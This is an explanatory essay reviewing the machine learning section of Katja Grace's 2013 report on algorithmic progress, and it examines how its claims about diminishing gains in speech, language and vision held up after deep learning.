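# The machine learning section of Katja Grace's 2013 report on algorithmic progress, and how it held up

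## What the 2013 report measured and what it found

Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) surveys how fast algorithms improve. Grace wrote it as a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. About ten of its fifty pages cover machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn a task from examples. Grace collected scores for programs that transcribe speech, parse sentences, translate text and recognise images, and concluded that gains in percentage accuracy were diminishing steeply. Deep learning dominated the following decade, as researchers trained ever larger neural networks on ever more data. Whether Grace's conclusion was a failed prediction, as a reader today may assume, depends on what she measured and how she worded the result.

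MIRI (2013) released the report on 2 August 2013 and described its purpose, in *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*, as shedding light on "intelligence explosion microeconomics". An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems repeatedly improve their own software, getting better at improving it each time. The microeconomics concerns how much improvement each round of effort produces. Grace reasoned that if the smartest minds are one day software, they may improve as quickly as their algorithms can, so it makes sense to study how existing algorithms have improved. If algorithms reliably became twice as good in half a year to five years, an intelligence explosion might take about that long. She also wanted to know whether progress comes smoothly or in jumps, since jumps would help a lucky group pull ahead of its rivals. She cautioned that past rates are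 weak indicators of progress after human-level AI, when the researchers would be more numerous and more capable.

### The headline and the subtraction behind it

Algorithmic progress here means better performance from the same amount of computing. Grace's main finding is that gains from algorithmic progress were roughly 50–100% as large as those from hardware, so algorithms supplied between a third and a half of the total improvement and hardware supplied the rest.

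The six domains differ a good deal in what they contribute to that figure. Boolean satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. Mixed integer programming is the problem of finding the best plan under constraints when some quantities must be whole numbers. Elo points rate players by their results, and a stone is a unit of handicap in Go.

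| Domain | Measure | Pace of progress | Part due to hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability | Performance in solver competitions | 5–15% a year | Little, since the machines barely changed |
| Chess and Go | Playing strength | About 50 Elo points a year in chess, one stone a year in Go | About half |
| Factoring | Largest number factored | About 5.5 digits a year | Unclear |
| Physics simulations | Effective computing speed | Exponential growth | About half |
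| Mixed integer programming | Solving speed | Doubling every year | None, since all versions ran on modern hardware |
| Machine learning | Mostly percentage accuracy | Steeply diminishing | No estimate |

Where someone had run old and new programs on the same machine, any speedup came from the software. Elsewhere, Grace estimated software's contribution: she took the overall progress in a domain, subtracted the approximate contribution of hardware, and attributed the rest to software.

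Chess is the clearest example. The best programs had gained around 50 Elo points a year for four decades, while the machines running them kept getting faster. According to folklore on chess forums, doubling processor speed adds 60 points. But when the Swedish Chess Computer Association changed its test machines in 2008, Grace could attribute only 0 to 30 points to the doubling in speed, after allowing for the extra processor cores and a new operating system. If, for illustration, processor speed doubles every two years, then at 60 points per doubling, hardware accounts for 30 of the 50 points a year and software for 20. At 30 points per doubling, hardware accounts for 15 and software for 35. Any hardware gain the estimate misses is counted as software progress. Grace called these estimates very noisy, and said only that they were consistent with hardware being responsible for about half of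 the improvement.

The 50–100% range is a rough summary of scattered results, and some domains fall outside it. If hardware doubles in speed every two years, satisfiability solvers that need ten percent less time each year are improving far more slowly than hardware, while integer programming solvers that double in speed every year are improving twice as fast as hardware.

Grace's report has held up decently as a rough summary. Grace suggested running historical algorithms on modern hardware, and several researchers later ran experiments of this kind. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) reviews the results. For mixed integer programming, one group found that hardware had become about 20 times faster and algorithms about 50 times better; for ordinary linear programming, the algorithms had improved about ninefold. A study of satisfiability solvers found that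 algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. In chess, hardware contributed roughly twice as much as software, which puts software's contribution at the bottom of Grace's range.

The 50–100% figure does not rest on the machine learning section. The charts in that section plot scores against the year or the amount of training data. They don't show the computing power used to get each score, and Grace does not try to subtract its effect. Computing power comes up only in an email in which the machine learning researcher Yann LeCun credits a recent success largely to an efficient implementation on graphics chips. The section therefore gives no estimate of how much of the progress in speech or vision came from better algorithms, which researchers tried to work out only later.

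### How later writers cite the figure

The report's abstract makes this easy to miss because it applies the figure to "tasks in these areas" without excluding any of the six areas. Later writers have handled it in different ways.

The economist Robin Hanson saw a draft and wrote a blog post, *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, about the rough parity between hardware and algorithmic progress. The passages he quoted from Grace concern chess, Go and physics simulations. *Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage 2015) cites the figure in a paragraph whose main example is deep learning. It attributes the figure to "several domains" without naming them, so a reader could easily assume they included neural networks.

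Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, were more careful. They listed chess, Go, physics simulations, mixed integer programming and satisfiability solvers, leaving out machine learning and factoring, the two domains for which Grace had no estimate of hardware's share. They also described the subtraction used for chess and Go, and warned that such estimates take a lot of judgment. Erdil and Besiroglu list all six domains, including machine learning, directly beside the 50–100% finding. The list correctly describes what the report covers, but their own paper is about machine learning, so the sentence reads as though Grace had measured the relative importance of algorithms in that field, which she had not.

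### The conclusion about machine learning

Grace states her conclusions about machine learning in two sentences of her summary. She writes that various forms of machine learning had shown "steeply diminishing progress in percentage accuracy" over recent decades, but that some vision tasks had recently seen faster progress. In the closing chapter she repeats the first claim, this time for "many areas", and leaves out the exception for vision, which makes the chapter gloomier than the summary.

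The evidence was thin. Some of it was expert opinion. Grace quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis and cites the speech researcher Roger K. Moore, both of whom saw progress levelling off well short of human ability. Most of the rest was charts from benchmarks, fixed tests used to compare systems from different years. The section has thirteen charts, twelve of them reprinted from other people's papers, slides and web pages. Nine show contest or evaluation results. The translation chart compares only 2008 and 2009, and the object recognition charts begin in 2008 or 2009, so most of the evidence about "recent decades" comes from a history of speech recognition tests, a short list of parsing scores and one chart of face recognition errors. The other four charts show how accuracy changed with the quantity of training data, which doesn't measure the pace of research from year to year.

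Grace described the report as "a collection of first glances" and, at the end, as a preliminary survey, and she said she had not analyzed the data extensively. She wrote that her data did not show much about the long-term course of particular problems. She made no forecast for machine learning. The closest thing to one is a pair of reprinted charts in which Moore extrapolated error rates in transcribing broadcast news down to zero. He estimated that one method would need between 600,000 and 10 million hours of training data to reach zero errors, but he gave no date.

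The deep learning boom had already begun when the report came out, and the report includes some evidence of it. AlexNet, the neural network that did more than any other to start the boom, won the ImageNet image recognition contest in the autumn of 2012. It mislabelled 16.4% of images, while every other entrant got at least 25% wrong, according to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*. The report came out some ten months later, and Grace last modified it in December 2013. LeCun's email is about this win, which he called "the recent defining moment in computer vision". Grace printed the email under the heading of anecdotal evidence, on the last page of the machine learning section. All her charts of object recognition came from other sources, so none of them shows the jump. The summary's remark about faster progress in vision presumably refers partly to it.

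### Percentage accuracy and the rate of error reduction

Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so yearly gains in percentage accuracy must eventually shrink, however well the research is going.

If a program's error rate halves in every period, from 40% to 20%, 10% and 5%, its accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, 90% and 95%. Progress is diminishing when measured in percentage points, with gains of 20, 10 and 5, but constant when measured by the share of remaining errors removed. In general, if a period starts with error rate *e* and removes a fraction *f* of the errors, accuracy rises by *f* × *e*, which shrinks as *e* falls even if *f* stays the same. On a logarithmic scale, these error rates fall along a straight line.

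Steeply shrinking gains in accuracy are in fact compatible with almost anything happening to the rate of error reduction:

| Error rate by period | Gains in accuracy (points) | Share of remaining errors removed |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, 20%, 10%, 5% | 20, 10, 5 | 50%, 50%, 50% |
| 40%, 20%, 8%, 2% | 20, 12, 6 | 50%, 60%, 75% |
| 40%, 20%, 15%, 13% | 20, 5, 2 | 50%, 25%, 13% |

Progress is speeding up in the second row and slowing down by both measures only in the third, although the middle column alone would suggest diminishing returns in all three cases. Hernandez and Brown make the same point when they say that going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is far more impressive than going from 89% to 94%. Both are gains of five points, but the first cuts errors by a factor of about 500, while the second does not quite halve them.

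Grace acknowledged this early in the report: "Progress that is slowing by one measure is always accelerating by some other measure". Her example was machine translation. Progress appeared to have slowed in percentage terms, but a point gained at around 90% accuracy arguably adds more to the software's usefulness than one gained at around 30%. She warned against choosing percentages just because they are intuitive, and thought that the right measure depends on the question being asked. Yet her summary of machine learning used only percentage accuracy. She correctly labelled her conclusion as being about percentage accuracy, but it does not establish that the rate of error reduction had fallen.

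Steady halving of errors can look like a slowdown when plotted as accuracy. Sarah Constantin made this mistake in *Performance Trends in AI* (2017), where she plotted accuracy on ImageNet and wrote that image recognition was slowing down. She then added a correction, this time using the negative logarithm of the error rate, which rises by the same amount each time errors halve. On that measure, improvement from 2010 to 2016 was roughly linear, apart from a jump in 2012. Her follow-up, *More on Progress in Image Recognition* (2017), replotted six more image benchmarks this way and found positive trends in all but perhaps one. The possible exception was MNIST, a test of reading handwritten digits, where the error rate took about five years to halve from its 1998 level and more than ten to come close to halving again. So some slowdowns remain even on this measure, and each benchmark needs checking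 separately.

### Which problems get measured

Grace's other warnings are about selection, which could instead make progress look faster than it was. People may write about the algorithms that have improved unusually fast, and some authors have an interest in showing progress, for instance when they are seeking funds. She therefore advised treating many of the estimates as optimistic, and trusting planned competitions more than tests put together in hindsight. The two kinds of evidence differ widely in her satisfiability data. On the industrial and handcrafted problems that recurred in the competitions, solving time fell by an average of 35% over two years. One problem that a researcher picked afterwards to illustrate progress took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001, though it is unclear on what hardware. A commenter in the discussion thread for *Algorithmic Progress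 in Six Domains* guessed that the choice of domains was also partly a matter of convenience, and that Grace had started with whatever data was easiest to obtain.

Easily measured qualities may also improve faster than vaguer ones, especially when developers use the measurements to guide their work. Grace gives the example of voice recognition, which is easy to test under fixed conditions. It is much harder to measure the range of conditions in which it works well, which is what users care about. Benchmark scores would then overstate useful progress, while percentage accuracy near the top of the scale would understate it. The machine learning section doesn't give enough information to tell which effect was larger.

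More systematic collections of scores came later. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017) gathered results on vision, language, speech and games for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and lists Grace's report among its inspirations. The research group AI Impacts reproduces Grace's summary on its page *Trends in algorithmic progress* and attaches "low confidence" to the 50–100% estimate. According to a note beneath the summary, nobody had updated its points for developments since 2013, and observers as of 2017 generally saw more progress in machine learning in particular.

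## The plateau expected in speech and language tasks

Grace relied on the views of two experts. Ernest Davis held that the best software for most language and vision tasks "tends to plateau out" well below human ability, after which improvement is extremely slow. Roger K. Moore held that programs for transcribing conversation were nearing a limit, with 20–50% of words still wrong. Moore's claim is easy to test because it includes a number. Davis's claim covers many tasks, and it held up much better for some than for others.

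### Davis's four stages

Davis described his pattern in an email to Chris Hallquist, who helped Grace collect information. First, an almost trivial method sets a fairly high baseline. For example, a program that matches each pronoun to the most recent candidate will be right about 75–80% of the time. Next, a medium amount of work, such as using statistics on short runs of words, brings a notable improvement. Third, researchers raise the score somewhat further with huge amounts of data and the best machine learning techniques available. Then "things get really tough", because researchers can only do more of the same, for steadily diminishing returns.

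One of Davis's examples was machine translation. Researchers score it with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a program's output overlaps with human translations in words and phrases. Davis recalled a researcher who had reached .37 when the competition had .35. The difference did not seem very impressive to Davis, but his colleague Ralph Grishman told him that two points of BLEU (.02) are really hard to gain.

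His other main example was information extraction, which means pulling specified facts out of text, such as the details of an earthquake from a newspaper story. The program FRUMP, which one doctoral student wrote in 1979 without machine learning, got about 40% of the facts right. Davis thought systems 35 years later scored in the mid-60s. He warned that the two figures were not comparable, since FRUMP was a toy program and might have done worse on a modern test. If so, the real improvement was larger than 25 points, and the example is weaker evidence of a plateau than the two figures suggest.

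*The Singularity and the State of the Art in Artificial Intelligence* (Davis, 2013) gives a reason to expect plateaus. In the sentence "I poured milk from the bottle to the cup until it was full", "it" means the cup, but if the last word is "empty", "it" means the bottle. Grammar doesn't settle which is meant, so a reader has to know what happens when someone pours milk. Simple rules can resolve many ambiguities, but Davis thought that a substantial fraction needed this sort of knowledge, which programs almost entirely lacked. On this view, software improves quickly while it works through the easy cases and then plateaus.

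### Moore's limit and the NIST chart

Speech researchers measure word error rate, which is the number of words a transcript gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. Moore (2010), in *Spoken Language Processing*, said that performance seemed to be levelling off toward a limit while the data needed for further improvement grew exponentially. Grace took the figure of 20–50% from a talk Moore gave in Oxford in January 2012.

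Her other evidence on speech recognition was a chart of error rates over the years for each kind of speech, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that ran the field's main contests. An earlier version, *History of DARPA speech recognition benchmark*, has separate curves for read, spontaneous, conversational and broadcast speech, and marks the error axis at 100%, 10% and 1%. Because that scale is logarithmic, a flattening curve reflects a real slowdown, not just the way percentage accuracy levels off as it nears 100%. In this respect, Grace's evidence for speech was better than her phrase "percentage accuracy" suggests.

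But the contests changed. Early results on broadcast news were improving fast. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reported a lowest error rate of 13.5%, down from 16.2% a year earlier. According to NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation*, the contests in this series included English telephone conversations in 2002, 2003 and 2004, but covered only meetings from 2005 to 2009. Meetings are harder to transcribe because there are several people in a room, often far from the microphone. The contests therefore don't show whether transcription of phone calls improved in those later years.

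Other results show that it had. The standard test is Switchboard, a set of phone calls between strangers about an assigned topic, which NIST used in 2000. In 2011, Microsoft researchers compared the older statistical method with a deep neural network on it. The older method had an error rate of 23.6% after training on about 300 hours of speech, and 17.1% after training on 2,000 hours. The neural network had an error rate of 16.1% after training on only the 300 hours. So by the time Moore gave his talk, at least two systems had error rates below 20% on Switchboard, one of them without deep learning. His range is a better fit for harder conversations, such as meetings, but it was too pessimistic about calls between strangers, even for its time.

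Grace's report does not mention this result, although it was two years old by then. The network had cut errors by about a third without additional data. Sarah Constantin's *Performance Trends in AI* treats the result as a break from a trend that had been levelling off, much like the jump in vision a year later.

### Extrapolating to zero errors

Grace reprinted two charts of speech recognition errors on broadcast news from Moore (2003), *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*. Moore noticed that in two studies by Lori Lamel and colleagues, error rates fell by roughly the same number of percentage points with each tenfold increase in training data. In one series from the first study, errors fell from 26.4% with 8 hours of speech to 21.0% with 140 hours. He extrapolated that errors would reach zero with 3 to 10 million hours of speech based on the first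 study's data, or 600,000 to 800,000 hours based on the second's.

The answer depends heavily on the assumption that the loss is constant in points. Suppose, as an invented example, that a system makes 30% errors after 100 hours of training. It could lose 6 points with each tenfold increase in data, or it could lose one fifth of its remaining errors:

| Hours of training speech | Losing 6 points per tenfold increase | Losing one fifth per tenfold increase |
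|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 24% | 24% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 19% |
| 100,000 | 12% | 15% |
| 1,000,000 | 6% | 12% |
| 10,000,000 | 0% | 10% |

The two curves are identical at 1,000 hours and only a percentage point apart at 10,000, so researchers cannot distinguish them with small experiments. At 10 million hours, the first curve reaches a word error rate of zero, while the second is still at 10%. The first curve must eventually break down, because extending it further would give a negative error rate.

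Moore's data does not clearly favour the straight line. In the second study, systems that learned from human transcripts had an error rate of 53.1% after 0.2 hours of training data, 33.3% after one hour, 20.7% after 33 hours and 18.0% after 123 hours. The error rate fell by about 28 points per tenfold increase in data over the first interval, 8 over the second and 5 over the third. If it kept falling in a straight line at the last of these rates, it would reach zero at around 800,000 hours, the top of Moore's range. If it instead kept falling by the same proportion as in the last interval, 22% per tenfold increase, it would still be about 7% at that point. The first study's results do lie close to a straight line, but they cover little more than one tenfold increase, and Moore had to extend them across almost five more.

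Developers have since trained systems on this much audio. OpenAI trained Whisper (2022) on 680,000 hours of speech, which is within the range from Moore's second study. Its error rate was 2.7% on clearly read audiobooks and 13.8% on Switchboard. A 2023 version used about 5 million hours, mostly with machine-made transcripts, and Google pretrained another model that year on 12 million hours without transcripts. None of these systems transcribes speech perfectly. They test the extrapolation only loosely, because Moore's figures were for English broadcast news, while Whisper's data came from the internet in many languages, with transcripts of uneven quality. On broadcast news, a 2019 IBM system trained on far less speech than Whisper had error rates of 5.9% and 6.5% on two test sets, compared with 2.8% and 3.6% for the best human transcribers.

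Grace presented the extrapolation as an estimate of when errors would reach zero, but Moore was using it to argue that more data alone was a hopeless strategy. He estimated that a ten-year-old child has heard about 10,000 hours of speech, and that a system with the same exposure would still make 10–20% errors. Eliminating errors would take between 4 and 70 human lifetimes of listening. He concluded that researchers needed a different approach, one that would make errors fall faster as data increased.

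Deep learning was such a change. By 2017, an IBM system trained on just under 2,000 hours of speech had a 5.5% error rate on Switchboard, which is harder to recognize than news speech. That is well below the error rate Moore's lines gave for news with five times as much training data. His 2003 argument has held up better than the limit he stated in 2012, because it explicitly depended on the methods staying the same.

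### Human parity in conversation

Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, reported that Microsoft's system was slightly more accurate than professional transcribers. They tested it on Switchboard and on CallHome, a set of more casual calls between friends and family. To measure human performance, they added the recordings to a commercial transcription firm's weekly workload without comment. One person typed each transcript and a second corrected it.

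In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) thought the resulting human error rates looked high, and IBM commissioned its own measurement. Three transcribers worked on the recordings, usually listening three or four times, and a fourth, more senior transcriber checked their work.

| Transcriber | Switchboard errors | CallHome errors |
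|---|---|---|
| Professionals, as Microsoft measured them | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Best of IBM's three transcribers, after checking | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |

On Switchboard the gap was small, and IBM's system slightly beat the weakest of the three transcribers whose work was checked, who had an error rate of 5.6%. On CallHome even the weakest had an error rate of only 7.8%, so the claim of parity there depended on comparing the machine with people who worked more quickly. The journal version of the Microsoft team's paper has a more modest title, *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*.

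Switchboard results also overstate how well machines recognise speech, because 36 of the 40 test speakers appear in the training data, some in as many as eight other conversations. Saon and colleagues noted that their models were very good at memorising speech patterns from training. To guard against overfitting, they also reported results on NIST tests from 2002 to 2004 that researchers had not used for over a decade. Their improvements carried over to those tests, but the error rates were higher. One of their networks had an error rate of 7.2% on Switchboard and about 10% on the others.

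A later system reached an error rate of 4.3% on Switchboard, lower than that of IBM's best transcriber, although its developers acknowledged that they had tuned its settings on the test itself. When another group corrected mistakes in the official transcripts and relaxed the scoring rules, the record fell to 2.3%, which leaves little room to measure further progress on the test. Moore had changed his mind well before then. In *Beyond Siri*, a lecture three years after the Oxford talk, Moore (2015) called automatic speech recognition "effectively a solved problem" and said the open challenge was to work out why someone had said something and what to do about it.

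That verdict was too generous for difficult recordings. In *WER we are and WER we think we are*, Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues (2020) were sceptical of the very low error rates in the literature. They tested commercial systems on their own set of conversations and found significantly more errors than in the best published results, according to VentureBeat's *Researchers find high error rates in commercial speech recognition systems*. Van Esch, Flynn and Golik (2021), all at Google, likewise concluded that systems with impressive benchmark scores struggle to generalise across uses.

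Speech recognition makes many more errors when the microphone is far from the speaker. On AMI, a collection of recorded meetings, Whisper had an error rate of about 17% with the speakers' headsets and 36% with a single microphone across the room. By 2025 a model from NVIDIA had cut the headset error rate to about 10%. Clean read speech is much easier, and Codesota's *Speech Recognition Benchmarks* (2026) gives error rates of 1.5–2% for modern systems. Moore's range of 20–50% was wrong for telephone conversations from the start, but ten years later a leading general-purpose system still had an error rate in that range when people talked over one another in a room with a distant microphone.

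### Parsing and translation

Parsing means working out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Grace listed accuracies of 60–77% in 1989, 90% in 1992, 92.0% in 2005, 90.6% in 2007 and 93.2% in 2008. These figures come from different papers and don't form a series. For the last three, Grace passed on a warning from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook that the numbers are not directly comparable and that parsers may have been overfitting to a few collections of text. Taken at face value, the figures show that parsers more than halved their errors in three years and then took sixteen more to remove about a third of the rest, which is the pattern Davis described.

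Progress in parsing had slowed, but neural networks then brought another large improvement. On the standard test of sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, the best parsers reached about 95% in 2018 and 96% in 2020. Even allowing for differences in scoring, they made roughly half as many errors as the parsers in Grace's list, or fewer.

The translation evidence does not show a slowdown. Grace reprinted a chart from NIST (2009) that compares the same teams' 2008 and 2009 systems on the same texts, with five comparisons for Arabic to English and five for Chinese to English. Nine of the ten scores rose, by between 0.4 and 3.5 BLEU points, and one fell by 2.4. The typical gain was a little under two points in one year, about the size of the improvement that Grishman had called really hard. The best score in each language also rose by nearly two points, so the gains did not come only from weak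 teams catching up. Two years are too few to show a trend either way. The impression that translation was stuck came from Davis's recollections.

A longer series would not necessarily have helped. *Performance Trends in AI* lists top scores for Arabic to English of 0.48 in 2008 and about 0.4 in 2012, but the test sets differed, so the drop doesn't show that translation got worse. For Google's new neural system in 2016, it gives BLEU scores of 0.404 for English to French and 0.263 for English to German. Constantin doubted that neural networks had raised BLEU scores at all, yet human judges rated Google's new translations far better than its old ones. BLEU gives little credit to a good translation that uses different words from the reference, so readers can notice progress that the scores don't reflect.

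More recent contests rely on human judges. In the 2024 contest of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), the general-purpose language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the best systems in nine of eleven language pairs. The organisers still considered translation unsolved. In 2025 they picked harder texts because easy ones no longer separated the best systems clearly. The plateau in translation, which had the least evidence of any in Grace's section, did not last.

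### Information extraction and Davis's way out

Davis's expectation came closest to holding in information extraction. His essay cites a program that looked for 33 types of event, such as deaths, in news articles. It had to find the word that signals each event, then the people and places involved, and then the role of each. Its F-score, which combines the share of the right items it found with the share of its answers that were right, was 56.9% for the signal words and 39.0% for the roles. By 2020 a leading neural system scored about 75% and 57% on the standard test with these event types. That is real progress after a decade of deep learning, but much less than the fall in errors on Switchboard.

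Davis was much further off about open-ended tasks. He wrote that asking a program to read a short story and answer questions about what was going on "would not even be plausible as a project". Language models now do this routinely. Sentence pairs like the one about the milk became a standard test of common sense, and by 2019 a neural language model got about 90% of them right. With enough training text, programs learned to resolve the ambiguities that he had expected to hold them back.

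Davis listed exceptions to the plateau, among them dictation, which already worked with 1–5% errors under favourable conditions, and his email to Hallquist mentioned Geoff Hinton's success in vision as a startling improvement. Nor did Davis claim that plateaus were permanent. He allowed that "conceptual breakthroughs" might transform the field, but saw no way to estimate how likely they were. He saw little reason to believe that the limitations would last another couple of decades, and even less to believe that they wouldn't. As Davis later pointed out, he wrote the essay in May 2012, months before deep learning's best-known success.

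Davis did make one prediction that can be checked against later events. He thought it very unlikely that any combination of computing power, "Big Data" and incremental advances in existing techniques would bring radical change without a conceptual breakthrough. Whether he was wrong depends on what counts as a breakthrough. The Transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models, may qualify. The gains in speech are harder to attribute to a breakthrough, because the large ones came before Transformers took over, and Xiong and colleagues wrote that the basic structures of their networks had been well known for a long time. They credited their progress to careful engineering and optimisation of those networks, which is close to the kind of incremental advance Davis expected to fall short.

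## Slow gains in image recognition and the jump of 2012

Grace's evidence on vision allows cleaner comparisons than her evidence on speech and language, because some contests scored several years' programs on the same pictures. Most of the vision evidence comes from PASCAL VOC, a yearly contest in recognising everyday objects, and from NIST's tests of face recognition. Progress in finding objects had slowed, while face recognition errors were falling faster than ever. The largest advance of the period, in 2012, appears only in an email.

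### The PASCAL VOC contests

PASCAL VOC covers twenty kinds of object, such as buses, cats and potted plants. In the classification task, a program determines whether a picture contains an object of a given kind. In detection, it also draws a box around each one, and in segmentation it marks the object's pixels. The usual score for the first two tasks is average precision. A program ranks its answers by confidence, and the score is high if the correct answers rank above the wrong ones.

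From 2009 the organisers added pictures to the test set but never removed any, so each later entry can also be scored on the 2009 pictures. *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge* (Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, 2014) compares all entries up to the last contest in 2012 in this way. The best classification scores rose for all twenty kinds of object, though not in every year. Segmentation improved steadily, and detection improved less strongly than classification. Some of the gains probably came from the growth of the main training set, from about 7,000 pictures in 2009 to 11,540 in 2011.

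Grace noted that progress in detection was slow in 2011. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) also wrote, in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, that the gains of 2010–2012 had been small and had come from combining systems and slightly varying successful methods. The winning detection program of 2012 had an average precision of about 41% across the twenty kinds of object, compared with about 82% for the winning classification program. Detection scores therefore had plenty of room to rise, so the slowdown was not a side effect of measuring in percentages.

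Grace also reprinted two plots by the vision researcher Deva Ramanan showing how the precision of several methods changed with the number of training examples. Like Moore's charts for speech, these plots hold each method fixed, so they can't show what a new method would do with more data. The plateau in detection ended when researchers trained a new method on about a hundred times as many pictures as PASCAL VOC supplied.

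### Face recognition errors

In NIST's face recognition tests, a program compares two photographs and decides whether they show the same person. *Multiple-Biometric Evaluation (MBE) 2010* (Grother, Quinn and Phillips, 2011) gives the share of true matches that leading programs missed when they wrongly matched one in a thousand pairs of different people. Grace charted these figures, and the last two columns below are derived from them.

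| Year | True matches missed | Improvement since previous test (points) | Misses removed per year, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 79% | – | – |
| 1997 | 54% | 25 | 9% |
| 2002 | 20% | 34 | 18% |
| 2006 | 2.6% | 17.4 | 40% |
| 2010 | 0.3% | 2.3 | 42% |

Progress in percentage points nearly stopped after 2006, but misses were falling proportionally more than four times as fast as in the 1990s. From 2002 to 2010, they fell by a steady factor of roughly eight every four years. This is the longest vision series in the machine learning section, and it is evidence against a general slowdown.

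The early figures are harder to compare than the later ones. The 1993 program needed someone to mark the eyes, and the test photographs changed between 1997 and 2002. Grother and colleagues argue that the two sets of photographs are comparable because a baseline program performed similarly on both. The 2002, 2006 and 2010 results in the table come from one collection of visa photographs, so the fastest part of the decline is the best measured.

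Visa photographs are easy, however, because the subjects cooperate and an official checks the picture. On police mugshots, the developer with the best visa result in 2010 missed about 4% of matches, more than ten times its miss rate on visa photographs. Grace also reports that the US Defense Department's annual spending on biometrics doubled between 2007 and 2011, to $770 million, so steady progress per year may have meant falling progress per dollar.

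### The "Google cat detector"

Grace mentions two larger advances only as anecdotes. Both concern ImageNet, a collection of more than 15 million labelled photographs in about 22,000 categories.

The first comes from *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), by Le, Ranzato and colleagues at Stanford and Google, which claims "a significant leap of 70% relative improvement" to 15.8% accuracy. The previous best was 9.3%, so accuracy rose by 6.5 points and the error rate fell from 90.7% to 84.2%, a relative reduction of only about 7%. The result was still hard to achieve, since random guessing would be right less than 0.005% of the time. But on an older version of ImageNet with about 10,000 categories, the same method raised accuracy only from 16.7% to 19.2%, a relative improvement of 15%.

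The team trained a neural network with a billion adjustable connections on frames from 10 million YouTube videos, using 1,000 machines for three days. Nobody had labelled the frames, but one neuron came to respond to cat faces, which gave the project its nickname. The researchers then trained the network on labelled ImageNet pictures. A version trained only on the labelled pictures reached 13.6% accuracy, so about two thirds of the gain did not depend on the unlabelled frames.

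In his 2013 email, LeCun called the cat detector "totally passé". By then a smaller network had done much better.

### AlexNet

That network was AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered in the 2012 ImageNet contest. The contest used 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training pictures. Each picture had only one official label, even if it showed several things. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account, describes a picture labelled "strawberry" that also contains an apple. To avoid penalising reasonable answers, the organisers allowed five guesses per picture. The top-5 error is the share of pictures whose official label is not among the five guesses.

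Davis's email placed Hinton's win at PASCAL VOC, but it was in the ImageNet contest. The mistake is understandable, because Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton's *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* described that contest as part of the PASCAL challenge. Researchers applied networks of this kind to PASCAL's tasks only later.

AlexNet is a convolutional neural network with eight layers and 60 million adjustable numbers. Its first layers are sets of small pattern detectors that the program slides across the picture, so a detector for a diagonal edge, for example, works wherever the edge appears. Later layers combine these patterns into more complex ones, and the last layer gives a probability for each of the 1,000 categories. During training, the program repeatedly changes the adjustable numbers to make the correct labels more probable. Krizhevsky's team let the network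 learn its visual features from the pixels, whereas earlier winners had used features designed by hand and left only the later steps to machine learning.

Training took five to six days on two graphics cards made for computer games. In the contest, the team's best entry had a top-5 error of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, a reduction of 42%. That entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on the whole ImageNet collection. Five networks trained only on the contest's data had a combined error of 16.4%. A single network had an error of 18.2%, which would still have won by eight percentage points.

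AlexNet also beat earlier methods on the pictures from the 2010 contest, so its lead was not the result of an easier test. Its error rate on those pictures was 17.0%, compared with 28.2% for that year's winner and 25.7% for the best method published since. Krizhevsky and colleagues also tried a slightly deeper version on the 10,000-category ImageNet, where it put the correct label first 32.6% of the time. The Google network, which used 1,000 machines, had done so 19.2% of the time.

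### Algorithms or hardware?

LeCun attributed the win to a well-established method, a "ridiculously efficient implementation" on graphics chips, a large dataset and eight months of trying tricks. These factors are hard to classify as either algorithmic or hardware progress.

LeCun and others had used the basic method, convolutional networks, to read handwritten digits around 1990. Some of the additions to it were algorithmic progress in the strict sense. One was a simpler formula for each artificial neuron's output, which let a small test network reach a given training error in a sixth of the steps. Another, dropout, switches off a random half of the neurons in some layers at each training step, so the network cannot rely on particular combinations of them. Dropout roughly doubled the number of steps needed, but without it the network overfitted badly, learning the training pictures too closely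 and doing worse on new ones.

The fast code is harder to classify because it does essentially the same arithmetic as slower code but finishes sooner. It contributes nothing to algorithmic progress defined as better results from the same number of operations, but a great deal if progress means better results from the same machine in the same time, which is what Grace's comparisons of old and new integer programming solvers measure.

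The subtraction that Grace used for chess would probably have missed much of the effect of graphics chips, even though they were a hardware advance. The method relies on hardware improving at a known, fairly regular rate. When researchers moved from ordinary processors to graphics chips, they gained a large amount of usable computing power all at once, and any gain beyond that rate would be counted as software progress.

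The dataset fits neither category, and each ingredient depended on the others. A network of this size would have overfitted on the tens of thousands of pictures in most earlier collections, and training it on a million would have been too slow without the chips and the code. There is therefore no single correct way to divide the gain among them. Hernandez and Brown later avoided the problem by measuring how much less computing newer networks needed to match AlexNet.

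### Results after 2012

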